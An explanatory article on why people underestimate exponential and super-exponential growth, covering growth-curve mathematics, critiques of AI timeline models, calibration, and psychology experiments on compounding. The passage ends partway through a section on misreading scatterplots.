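# Why people misjudge exponential and super-exponential technological change, and whether simulation and visualisation improve calibration

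## What are exponential and super-exponential growth, and what is good calibration?

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by the same percentage in every period. Debts at compound interest, epidemics in their early weeks, and some technologies over long stretches all grow this way. Psychologists have run experiments on the bias since the 1970s. Teichman and Zamir (2022) argue in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* that it leads people to borrow too much and save too little, and that it helps explain why governments reacted late to COVID-19. The bias matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because forecasters extrapolate from quantities that double within months, and some expect the doubling times to shorten.

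A growth forecast can go wrong because the arithmetic is wrong, the assumed growth rate is wrong, or the forecaster is too confident in the result. A clearer graph might prevent arithmetic errors but do nothing to correct a wrong growth rate, so the terms need precise definitions.

### The shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period. In Teichman and Zamir's example, an author who writes five pages a day has 5 pages after one day, 10 after two and 15 after three. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If a microorganism and all its descendants split every three seconds, their number grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. The time the quantity takes to double, called the doubling time, therefore stays constant.

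An S-curve, whose standard form is the logistic curve, starts exponential and then slows towards a ceiling. *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) gives the example of a pair of sheep on an island, whose descendants multiply freely until food runs short. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

Write Q for the quantity, Q₀ for its starting value and t for time. Then:

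- Linear: Q = Q₀ + a × t, where a is the amount added per period.
- Exponential: Q = Q₀ × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time.
- Logistic: Q = K / (1 + (K/Q₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T)), where K is the ceiling and T is the doubling time far below it.

Super-exponential growth has no single formula, but one equation covers a large family of cases. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems. In this equation, a quantity Q grows at a speed of k × Q^r, where k is a constant. If r is 0, the speed does not depend on Q, and growth is linear. If r is 1, doubling Q doubles its speed, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling Q more than doubles its speed, and growth is super-exponential. Subtracting a term that stays tiny until Q nears a ceiling turns exponential growth into logistic growth.

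A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles in the first 10 months could keep growing in several ways. Under linear growth, it gains another 1 every 10 months. Under exponential growth, it doubles every 10 months, or grows about 7.2% a month. In the super-exponential example here, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last: 10 months, then 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. The table also includes an S-curve that starts at nearly the same pace as the exponential but levels off at 100.

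| Months | Linear | S-curve, ceiling 100 | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 60 | 7 | 39 | 64 | 415 |
| 90 | 10 | 84 | 512 | 3.8 million |

If the first doubling takes 10 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings take 100 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. Setting that equal to 60 gives n of about 8.7, and 2^8.7 is about 415, the figure given for 60 months. At 30 months the three curved cases are still at 7, 8 and 10, close enough that noise in the data could hide the difference.

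Graphs of such quantities often use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances mean equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher growth rate. Linear growth gradually flattens, an S-curve starts straight and levels off, and super-exponential growth bends upward. The axis also shrinks differences that look large on an ordinary one. For example, 64 and 415 are only a little under three doublings apart.

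### Why the shrinking doublings run out on a fixed date

The doubling times in the last column, 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. It equals the first term divided by the fractional reduction, 10 / 0.1, or 100 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 100 months, and the formula reaches infinity at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. Sornette and Cauwels give a more extreme example, in which a population of two grows at 2% a year and the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. The doubling times are 34.65 years, then half of that, then a quarter, and so on, and they add up to 69.3 years.

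Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the rule of 10% shorter doublings in *Timelines Forecast* to project the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate. They started from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave super-exponential growth a probability of 45%, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. They published a replacement for the model in December 2025. A computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out the algebra in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. With those numbers, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. For 2030, the formula gives a negative number with an imaginary part, which cannot be a length of time.

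titotal's more damaging criticism is that the starting value has no influence on the date of the singularity. A system that could manage only nanosecond-long tasks would reach an infinite time horizon in the same month as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The date depends only on the first doubling time and the assumed reduction in each later one, which the original forecast took as given at 10%, with no range around it. titotal grants that the curve could serve as an approximation over a short period, and the forecasters did switch to another method once the time horizon passed a threshold. But anyone using the curve needs to justify the reduction and say where the curve stops.

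The growth in the worked example has to stop before month 100. The fiftieth doubling would have to finish in under two days and the hundredth in about 13 minutes, but whatever produces the growth (building a chip, training a model, raising a child) takes some time. Ord shows that if growth feeds on itself and each round of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, it can still be super-exponential but cannot reach infinity on any date, however large each improvement is. World population is an example of such growth ending early. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that the population had grown faster than exponentially for most of known history, on a path compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. The growth rate peaked in 1970, some 80 years before that date.

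Some super-exponential curves have no such date. Suppose the doublings take 10 months, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. This growth looks much faster than growth under the 10% rule, and by month 60 the quantity has doubled 226 times. But the doubling times have no finite sum, so the quantity stays finite at every date. Ord shows that super-exponential growth without a singularity, which includes double exponentials, needs only slightly different assumptions from growth with one. A forecast of super-exponential growth therefore has to specify how quickly the doubling time falls.

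### Compounding error and rate error

People make a compounding error when they know the growth rate but work out its consequences incorrectly, and a rate error when they compound correctly from a growth rate that turns out to be wrong. Someone who sees only the resulting forecast may not be able to tell which error produced it.

People can underestimate exponential growth because they compound incorrectly or because they have the wrong growth rate, and the two errors can produce similar answers. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) told Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of a disease and that cases grew by 26% a day, then asked for an intuitive guess at the total after 30 days. The correct answer is 999,253, but the median answer was 15,000. Since the students had been given the right rate, this was a compounding error. An epidemiologist who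 wrongly believed that cases were growing by 9% a day would get a similar answer, 12,923, from a spreadsheet with no arithmetic errors. Lessons in compound growth might help the students, but the epidemiologist would need better data.

Small rate errors lead to large forecast errors over long periods. In the worked example, a forecaster who takes the doubling time to be 12 months instead of 10 expects the quantity to reach 32 after five years, half the true 64. Assuming a constant rate when the rate is rising is also a rate error, and it gives a forecast of 64 when the true value is 415. Sornette and Cauwels found the same problem with an exponential curve fitted to the price of Bitcoin before its fall in late November 2013. The curve implied growth of almost 700% a year, much too high for most of the period and too low for the final stage.

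Even people who explain exponential growth for a living can miscalculate it. In April 2024 the University of Kansas issued a press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, about experiments by the business scholars Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner. The release offers readers a choice between a billion dollars and the money from doubling a penny 64 times, which it values at "more than 184 billion dollars". The actual sum is 2^64 cents. That number is one more than the count of grains in the legend about the inventor of chess, who asked for one grain on the first of the board's 64 squares and twice as many on each square after it. Teichman and Zamir give the count as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. The pennies are therefore worth about $184 quadrillion, a million times the figure in the release.

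The digits 184 are right, so somebody presumably multiplied correctly and then dropped six zeros when naming the result. The advice to take the pennies still holds, since either sum is more than a billion. But a penny passes $175 billion after only 44 doublings, so the error is equivalent to leaving out the last 20. A mistake that large about the price of a house would probably not get into print.

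### Calibration and prediction intervals

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and results. A forecaster is well calibrated at the 80% level if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. Forecasters usually express uncertainty about a quantity as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Well-calibrated 90% intervals contain the outcome about nine times in ten.

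A forecaster can pass this test and still be of little use. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 rounds of something like weather forecasting. In each round the computer drew a number for the current state of the weather and then an outcome scattered around that state. The "ideal" forecaster saw the state before forecasting, while the "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run range every time. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome in 90.0% of rounds and the climatological forecaster's in 90.7%, so the two were about equally well calibrated. But the climatological intervals were 4.65 units wide on average, against 3.29 for the ideal forecaster.

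Gneiting and colleagues call the missing quality sharpness, meaning how concentrated a forecast is, and they want forecasters to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated. Scoring rules reward calibration and sharpness together. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. On a related score for whole ranges of outcomes, where lower is also better, the ideal forecaster averaged 0.56 and the climatological one 0.78.

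The opposite failing is to be right on average but much too confident. For example, a forecaster might predict the dates of technical milestones with errors that average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 months. If the forecaster gives a 90% interval of plus or minus 5 months around each date, only about 38% of the milestones will fall inside. The intervals would need to extend about 16 months on either side to contain 90% of them.

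Most people err in this direction. Moore and Healy's *Trouble With Overconfidence* reports that when researchers ask people for 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile, the intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Training does not reliably correct this. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* examined 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the experts were 53% confident on average and correct 23% of the time. Calibration seems to depend on how far ahead people forecast. In 2024, economists writing on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that the uncertainty stated in the same survey matched the forecasters' errors reasonably well up to a year ahead, but not beyond that. Technology forecasts usually look more than a year ahead.

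When growth compounds, an interval that reflects a forecaster's uncertainty can be lopsided as well as wide. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the doubling time of the quantity in the worked example lies between 8 and 12 months, and that growth will stay exponential. After 60 months, the interval for the quantity runs from 32 to 181, with a central figure of 64. After 120 months, it runs from 1,024 to 32,768. The forecaster's uncertainty about the doubling time is the same in both cases, but the top of the range has gone from about 6 times the bottom to 32 times. Someone who instead writes "64, give or take 20" for month 60 is claiming, probably without noticing, that the doubling time lies between about 9.4 and 11 months.

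## How badly do people underestimate exponential growth?

People underestimate exponential growth only slightly when it is slow and lasts a few periods, but by a very large amount when it is fast or lasts many periods. Most people can estimate five years of interest at 5% nearly correctly. For forty years of saving, or a few weeks of an epidemic, the typical guess is about a third of the true figure. In one early experiment, most people guessed less than a tenth of the true figure.

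### The first experiments

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiments on exponential growth bias in 1975. They asked people to continue series of the form e^(bx) by intuition, where e is about 2.718, x counts the periods and b sets the speed of growth. When b is 1, the series begins 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 after rounding, and its tenth term is 22,026. Teichman and Zamir report that in one experiment, 90% of participants gave answers below half the correct value and two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of it, which for that tenth term would mean less than about 2,200.

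Wagenaar and Sagaria concluded that people continue a series at a constant but far too low growth rate. In their model, people use only a fraction β of the true exponent. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, give β as typically below 0.2. Even at 0.2, someone who sees a quantity double every period will continue it as if it grew by 15% a period. They will expect it to quadruple over the next ten periods, when it will actually grow 1,024-fold. Wagenaar and Timmers also found that showing people more data points did not help.

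In 1979 Wagenaar and Timmers published three more experiments as *The Pond-and-Duckweed Problem*. If duckweed, a floating plant, doubles the area it covers every day and fills a pond on day 30, it covers only half the pond on day 29. According to the summary in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019), people underestimated fast growth even when the researchers presented it without numbers, and so did trained professionals and students who had learned about the bias.

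*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people made considerably smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones, in both numbers and graphs. A growing statistic can be turned into a shrinking one by inverting it, for example by giving the land per person instead of the people per square kilometre. Even with decreasing series, only about a quarter of the people who saw numbers answered correctly.

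Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, judged an increasingly cited "seminal study" in this field to be seriously flawed, and considers the case a reminder that experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics too. Studies from the 1970s are therefore weak evidence for the exact size of the error. There is much stronger evidence for its direction, because later researchers found it again with different tasks and larger samples, often while paying people for accurate answers. Later research has given less support to the β model.

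### A scale from linear to correct

People seem to handle a growth rate well enough until it has to compound. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff (2012) asked what $100 would be worth after one period at 4%. More than 70% of participants correctly answered $104, but on the other questions about steady growth, 17% of answers were correct. Simply applying too low a growth rate would not explain this gap, because it would also produce wrong answers after one period, before there is any interest on interest.

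Levy and Tasoff's own model has a parameter α for how much of the compounding a person takes into account. They imagine a saver who believes that their money is in two accounts. One compounds at α times the true interest rate. The other collects the rest of the interest, worked out on the original sum only, and pays nothing on it. If the true rate is i and the money grows for n periods, the saver expects it to be multiplied by:

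(1 + α × i)^n + (1 − α) × i × n

The formula reduces to correct compound growth, (1 + i)^n, when α is 1, and to linear growth, 1 + i × n, when α is 0. At 10% growth per period over 30 periods, the true multiple is 17.4 and the linear guess is 4. An α of 0.5 gives 1.05^30 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 30, which is 4.3 + 1.5, or about 5.8.

| Periods at 10% growth | Linear guess (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | Correct (α = 1) |
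|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 4 | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| 60 | 7 | 21.7 | 304 |

People with an α of 0.5 therefore expect 82% of the true value after 10 periods, a third of it after 30 and 7% after 60, rather than half of it each time. Because the same person can seem fairly accurate over a short horizon and very inaccurate over a long one, error sizes from different studies are hard to compare unless the growth rates and periods match.

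Levy and Tasoff measured α online in 569 people recruited from a representative panel of American households. Participants had a week, could use any tool or ask anyone for help, and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. The median α was 0.53 and the mean was 0.60. A third had an α of zero, meaning they ignored compounding completely, and only 4% were within 0.01 of the correct value. To someone with the median α, 10% growth over 30 periods would look like a sixfold rise.

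In money terms, the errors were smaller than those of 1975. On questions where the bias should produce underestimates, the median answer was about 70% of the correct one. But the growth rates were also lower, and some participants evidently used a calculator, since the most common answer was exactly correct. The bias also seems fairly stable within a person. Levy and Tasoff gave a second set of questions to 126 people whose α had been zero, and 78 of them had an α of zero again.

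### Savings and debts

McGowan and colleagues ran four experiments in Ireland to test whether people find regular saving, as in a pension, harder to judge than a single deposit. In the first, they asked 77 members of the public, recruited for a television programme on personal finance, what €1,000 would be worth at 5% a year. The median answer for five years was €1,250, which matches linear growth and is only 2% below the correct €1,276. For 20 years, the median answer was 84% of the correct €2,653. Linear growth would give €2,000, or 75%, so by this measure the typical participant allowed for a little compounding, although McGowan and colleagues call this answer linear too.

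The same people did much worse when they were asked to imagine paying in €1,000 every year. After 40 years the fund would hold €126,840, but the median answer was about €43,000, or 34% of that. Deposits alone would come to €40,000, so the typical participant expected interest to add only about €3,000. Even simple interest, with no compounding, would add €41,000. A quarter of the answers were below about €24,000, far less than the total deposits.

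Exponential growth bias cannot explain why some people estimate that regular savings will be worth less than the total deposited. McGowan and colleagues conclude that people also fail to add up the deposits. Levy and Tasoff found the same pattern in the United States, where a third of the answers to questions about regular saving were below the total deposited. Studies that measure the bias with pension questions will therefore overstate it unless they separate the two mistakes.

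In later experiments, McGowan and colleagues asked about the cost of starting a pension late, which is closer to how people think about the decision. Participants still underestimated growth substantially. Practice with a calculator that showed the cost of delay reduced the error somewhat, mainly among people with more education and people without a pension. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, McKenzie and Liersch (2011) had found that most of their participants, mostly undergraduates, expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years.

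In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for the bias in people's finances, using American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. The surveys asked people to estimate the interest rate on a loan from its repayments, and according to Levy and Tasoff, 98% guessed too low. People with a larger bias had more short-term debt relative to their income, kept less of their wealth in shares and had a lower net worth.

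The survey question may test more than whether people understand compounding. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays it in 12 monthly instalments of $100. They pay $200 in interest, so they might call the rate 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%. Nearly all of that gap arises because the borrower owes the full $1,000 for only the first month and less every month after that. Someone could understand compound growth and still miss this, so 98% is probably too high an estimate of how many people have the bias.

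Levy and Tasoff found a similar link to savings with their more direct measure. Among the 296 participants whose finances they could check, an α of 1 was associated with about 62% more in savings and investments than an α of 0, after adjusting for income, education and age. This is a correlation, and people who are more interested in money may both save more and learn how compound interest works.

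A laboratory experiment gives better evidence that the bias itself can lead to overspending. Levy and Tasoff asked 82 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles to feed a simulated dog over several days, with savings and debts growing at 75% a day. Participants earned more if they spread the food well. When the dog's whole income arrived on the last day, so that every earlier meal had to be bought on credit, about 70% of them ran out of money before the end. Participants who saw their balance after each choice went bankrupt about as often as those who didn't (68% against 74%), and Levy and Tasoff found no sign that anyone learned over the session. An interest rate of 75% a day is much higher than any rate in ordinary household finance.

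### Forecasting a real epidemic

*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) tested how well people could predict the growth of COVID-19 while it was spreading around them. In March 2020, the study recruited people in 43 countries through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw three weekly case counts from an unnamed country (Germany, the United States, France or Spain) and was asked to predict the next two. Participants earned a bonus for predictions within 5% of the true number.

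| Stretch of the epidemic | Week | Actual cases, average of the four countries | Median prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1,540 | 521 |
| Early | 5 | 9,189 | 1,081 |
| Later | 4 | 17,450 | 9,500 |
| Later | 5 | 55,934 | 18,000 |

The table compares a median guess with an average over countries, so it gives only a rough idea of the error, especially for the early weeks. But the individual answers also show underestimation. On a logarithmic scale, the median prediction for week 4 missed 42% of the rise since week 3. The predictions curved upwards too little, though Banerjee and colleagues could not show that they were strictly linear. By contrast, they report that when Fetzer and colleagues gave people the growth pattern of an invented disease, a linear model described the median participant well.

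It isn't clear how much of this underestimation was a compounding error. Nobody told Banerjee's participants the growth rate, so they had to infer it from three numbers and then decide whether it would last. Someone who expected lockdowns to slow the spread would have given a low prediction without any mistake in arithmetic. Banerjee and colleagues also chose four countries that the virus had already hit hard by 21 March. Growth had continued in such countries almost by definition, so expecting it to slow was bound to look like a bias. If they had included places where the outbreak died out, some of the same predictions would have been too high.

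People in countries with at least 1,000 cases made larger errors than those in countries with fewer than 100, so living through more of the epidemic did not seem to help. Participants with a larger bias also reported following safety advice less closely. Participants who saw the case counts as plain numbers made smaller errors than those who saw a graph.

### Education and expertise

General education offers little protection. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between α and education, and participants who knew what kind of mathematics the questions required did not do significantly better. Schonger and Sele tested university students who knew about exponential growth bias and still showed it. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies that found the bias even among people with advanced education in mathematics.

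Knowledge of mathematics or finance seems to help. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Those who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less. McGowan and colleagues cite other studies in which people familiar with compound interest and inflation made smaller errors.

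Their own test of experts gave the most encouraging result: as a group, the experts had no bias towards low answers. At a conference on economics and psychology, 39 people, almost all academic researchers, had 30 seconds per question and no calculator. For €1,000 left for 30 years at 5%, the correct answer is €4,322, and the median answer was €4,500. For €1,000 paid in every year, the correct answer is €69,761, and the median was €75,000.

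Individually, the economists were not very accurate. On the first question, a quarter of them gave answers below 58% of the correct value, and another quarter gave answers nearly four times the correct value or higher. They evidently knew that they had to adjust for compounding, but not by how much. The average of many such experts' guesses might be useful, but a single expert's quick guess could be far too low or far too high. The sample was small, and the questions were about interest, which economists think about more than most people do. Expertise in a subject other than compounding may not help as much.

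### When people guess too high

Some people overestimate exponential growth. Nine of the 77 members of the Irish public guessed more than double the correct value of the single deposit after 20 years. In the early weeks of the epidemic data, a few huge predictions pulled the average prediction in Banerjee's study above the true number, although the median was far below it. Reporting only averages can therefore hide the bias towards underestimation.

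Other overestimates are predictable and come from the same neglect of compounding. If an investment gains 10% and then loses 10%, $100 becomes $110 and then $99. Someone who averages the two percentages expects to break even. Levy and Tasoff asked about an asset whose gains and losses cancelled out exactly, as a 25% gain followed by a 20% loss would. Only 20% of participants saw that its value would not change, while 58% expected it to rise and 22% to fall.

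When something shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, linear thinking makes the fall look too fast. Something that loses 10% of its value every year is still worth 59% of its original price after five years, but a linear estimate gives 50%. Levy and Tasoff found that people who got such questions wrong tended to underestimate the remaining value. The β model predicts the opposite, which is another reason to prefer α.

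People can also overestimate the start of a rising curve and underestimate its end. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), participants asked to recall five days of case counts overestimated the first three days and underestimated the last two.

### Do people know they are getting it wrong?

People who know they misjudge exponential growth can correct for it with a calculator. Only 6% of participants in Levy and Tasoff's national sample reported using an online calculator, although all were free to do so. Their median α was 0.96, compared with 0.56 for the rest, where 1 means perceiving exponential growth accurately and 0 means treating it as linear. Some of this difference may reflect who chooses to use a calculator, but it suggests that most participants did not use an easy remedy that was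 available to them.

Levy and Tasoff then asked students at the Claremont Colleges in California the most they would pay to see the correct answer before giving their final one. An exact answer earned $25, and the payment fell to nothing if the answer was off by half. The rules made it best to bid honestly, so a student who expected to earn $15 without help should have been willing to pay $10. On average, the students' errors cost them $13.94 a question, but they were willing to pay only $5.76 to avoid them. In effect, they expected to earn 74% more than they did.

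People might bid low for reasons other than overconfidence, such as a habit of looking for bargains or wanting to solve the problem themselves. But two features of the experiment should have pushed bids up. The instructions included a worked example in which the best bid was $15.50, and a cautious person would pay extra for a certain $25. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, add that people overrate how well they would do with a spreadsheet. They argue that this explains why the market has not corrected the bias, because the people who most need financial tools and advice do not see why they should pay for them.

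Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth: Are People Aware of Their Errors?*, also paid participants according to their results and found that they strongly overestimated their own accuracy. Cordes and colleagues distinguish arithmetic problems, which a pocket calculator can solve, from conceptual problems, such as a general misunderstanding of exponential growth, which remain even with a calculator. For example, a person who believes that 30 periods of 10% growth add up to 300% can correctly multiply 30 by 10 on a calculator and still have the wrong growth figure.

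## Why do people underestimate exponential growth?

Compounding is hard to do in the head, but that alone doesn't explain exponential growth bias, because difficult arithmetic might produce high guesses as readily as low ones. To explain why the guesses are too low, psychologists have suggested that people start from the latest value and adjust too little, that they expect straight lines, that they have learned from experience that growth slows down, that they mistake one curve for another on a graph, and that they resist conclusions they dislike.

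### Arithmetic or misunderstanding?

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer asked 76 second-year business students at a German university the same 14 questions about household finance twice, first with pen and paper and then with a pocket calculator. The students had studied compound interest in their first year. To separate conceptual errors from arithmetic ones, the researchers treated any error that remained with the calculator as conceptual.

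| Type of question | Median error, no calculator | Median error, calculator | Answers within 10%, calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sum growing at a steady rate | 74% | 0% | 89% |
| Difference between two investments | 71% | 0% | 87% |
| Growth after fees or inflation | 73% | 0.1% | 78% |
| A deposit every year | 94% | 91% | 10% |

The calculator removed almost all of the error on everything except regular saving. The typical student knew that €10,000 at 10% a year for 32 years comes to 10,000 × 1.1^32, but couldn't work out without it that this is about €211,000.

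Mistakes about regular saving may have little to do with compounding. In one question, students had to say what saving €1,000 a year would be worth after 36 years at 9%. The answer is €257,376 if each deposit is made at the start of the year. A student who compounds the first €1,000 correctly but forgets the other 35 deposits gets €22,251, which is 91.35% too low. Cordes and colleagues report a median error of 91.35% for these questions too, so this was probably the typical mistake. It would also explain why so many people in the Irish and American studies expected a pension to be worth less than they had paid in, since €22,251 is well below the €36,000 deposited.

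These students had near-perfect scores on tests of numeracy and financial literacy, so their results are weak evidence of how well other people understand compounding. In Levy and Tasoff's national sample, a third of people had an α of zero even though they could use a calculator. Misunderstanding is probably much more common among the general public than among business students.

Even the business students tended to underestimate growth when they had no calculator. Their median answer was 54% too low when the question ran forward in time and 41% too high when it ran backward, for example when it asked how much to invest today to have €100,000 in 30 years. Someone who leaves out part of the compounding would make both mistakes. So when the students could not evaluate a formula they knew, they fell back on an intuition that underestimated growth, and the difficulty of the arithmetic does not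 explain that bias.

The students also had a poor sense of what was going wrong. Without the calculator, they gave themselves a 37% chance, on average, of being within 10% of the right answer, but only 8% of their answers were. They offered €8.27 to use a calculator on the simplest questions, where it improved their pay by €8.23. They offered €8.65 to use it on questions about regular saving, where it improved their pay by only €1.62. They evidently noticed that they were unsure but couldn't tell whether a calculator would help.

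On average these students bid too much for help, whereas Levy and Tasoff's students bid too little. Cordes and colleagues suspect that asking people how confident they were, just before asking for a bid, made them notice their doubts.

### Starting from the latest value

When people extend a trend on a graph, their forecasts tend to fall below a rising trend and above a falling one. Forecasting researchers call this trend damping. The usual explanation used to be anchoring, in which people start from the last value they saw and adjust it too little in the direction of the trend.

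If people underestimated growth because they anchored and then adjusted too little, they should flatten every trend, including gentle ones. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested this by showing 299 British volunteers graphs of sales figures that followed a straight line with some random scatter. The volunteers clicked where they expected the next eight points to fall. On the steepest line, which rose by 6.2 pixels a period, their forecasts rose by 5.4, as anchoring predicts. But on the shallowest line, which rose by 0.6 pixels, their forecasts rose by 0.9, and by 1.2 when there was more scatter, which adjusting too little can't explain. In another experiment, people shown curves that were levelling off predicted too much growth.

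People's forecasts seemed to move towards the slopes they were used to. Harvey and Reimers showed two groups the same line, which rose by 3.8 pixels a period with heavy scatter. People whose other graphs had shallower lines continued it at 3.2 pixels a period, and those whose other graphs had steeper lines continued it at 3.9. Anchoring on a graph's last point doesn't explain why the other graphs would affect the forecasts.

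This is good evidence against anchoring as the cause of damping on graphs. It doesn't rule out anchoring in mental arithmetic, where a person might work out the first few years of interest and then adjust upward too little.

### Expecting a straight line

In function-learning experiments, psychologists study how people learn relationships between quantities. A participant sees one quantity, such as the length of a bar, guesses another that depends on it, and then sees the right answer. People's first guesses tend to follow a rising straight line, which is also the relationship they learn fastest. Falling lines take longer to learn, and U-shaped curves take longer still.

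A 2007 experiment at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used chains of people to reveal this expectation. The 288 psychology students were divided into 32 chains of nine. In each round, a student saw a horizontal bar and set the height of a vertical one. After 50 rounds with feedback, each student did 50 more without it, and those answers became the "correct" answers for the next student in the chain. The first student in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a completely random pairing.

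Of the 32 chains, 28 converged on a rising straight line, most of them within a few students. These included 20 of the 24 chains that had not started with one. Three others ended on a falling line, and one never converged.

A chain of learners reveals their expectations because each learner passes on a mixture of what they saw and what they expected to see. Suppose the learners share a prior probability p(h) for each possible relationship h, and p(d | h) is the probability of seeing data d if h is true. By Bayes' rule, a learner who sees d should give h a probability proportional to p(d | h) × p(h). If each learner picks a relationship with that probability and generates data from it for the next learner, then after enough learners the chance of finding h in the chain is p(h), whatever the original data were.

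So a rising straight line seems to be many people's default. It is less certain that this default explains exponential growth bias. None of the chains began with an exponential curve, and the students matched bar lengths in random order rather than watching something grow. A chain also magnifies a bias that may be quite small in one person.

People can also abandon the default expectation of straight lines when the data are clear. In his lecture slides *La perception des graphiques*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2025) describes a test in which he and Lorenzo Ciccione showed people straight, bent, quadratic and wavy lines that all had the same slope at the right-hand edge. Anyone who continued each line in its final direction would have given the same answer for all four. Participants gave different answers for different shapes, so they had recognised something about each curve. That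 expectation should therefore matter most when the data are few or noisy, or when people have no graph to look at.

### A habit that suits growth that slows

Harvey and Reimers think damping is a sensible habit that people learn because growth usually slows. Animal populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies often follow S-curves. Someone who sees the steep part of such a curve and forecasts slower growth will be right more often than someone who extends the trend.

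According to Harvey and Reimers, Gardner and McKenzie found in 1985 that forecasting software also made better longer-range forecasts when it flattened, or damped, the trends in 1,001 real data series, and a later competition with 3,003 series confirmed this. Gardner and McKenzie concluded that noisier series need more damping, and people do damp more when there is more noise.

People's tendency to predict too little growth could be an artefact of the experiments. In most of them each person sees many graphs, and someone who is unsure about one might reasonably drift towards the average of the rest. Harvey and Reimers therefore ran a third experiment in which each person saw only one graph. People still predicted too little growth for both straight lines and accelerating curves, so the habit must come at least partly from outside the laboratory. The evidence for the opposite error, predicting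 too much growth for a curve that is levelling off, was much weaker. That error appeared only when the researchers excluded about a quarter of the participants as outliers.

The weak point of this theory is that nobody has measured the typical trend people are supposed to have learned. Without a separate measurement, the theory can fit nearly any result. If people underestimate growth, researchers can assume the trend was steeper than people are used to, and if people overestimate it, researchers can assume the trend was shallower.

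The best independent check is an experiment Gideon Keren published in 1983. He asked people in Canada and Israel to continue a table of food prices that rose exponentially. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis, who had lived with much higher inflation, were much closer. Harvey and Reimers point out that this is what we would expect if people learn from the growth around them. Canadians and Israelis also differ in other ways, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

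Harvey and Reimers's accelerating curves were not exponential, unlike Keren's prices. The steepest rose with time to the power of 2.25, so its increases kept getting larger while its percentage growth fell. Their experiments therefore show that people underestimate acceleration in general, and exponential growth would be a harder case of the same problem.

If damping is a learned habit, whether it counts as an error depends on the question. When a savings question fixes the interest rate for 30 years, growth cannot slow, so a person who damps it is wrong. An experimenter's series also continues as programmed, so damping it always looks like a bias. But growth in a real epidemic or technology may well slow. Some of what psychologists have measured as exponential growth bias is probably a reasonable habit applied to questions in which growth doesn't slow.

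### Mistaking one curve for another

People do not always underestimate an exponential curve when they can see it. Ciccione and colleagues varied the amount of noise in the scatterplots they showed participants. When the points lay exactly on the curve, participants extended exponential growth accurately, whether they pointed to a position or gave a number. They underestimated it when the points were scattered around the curve.

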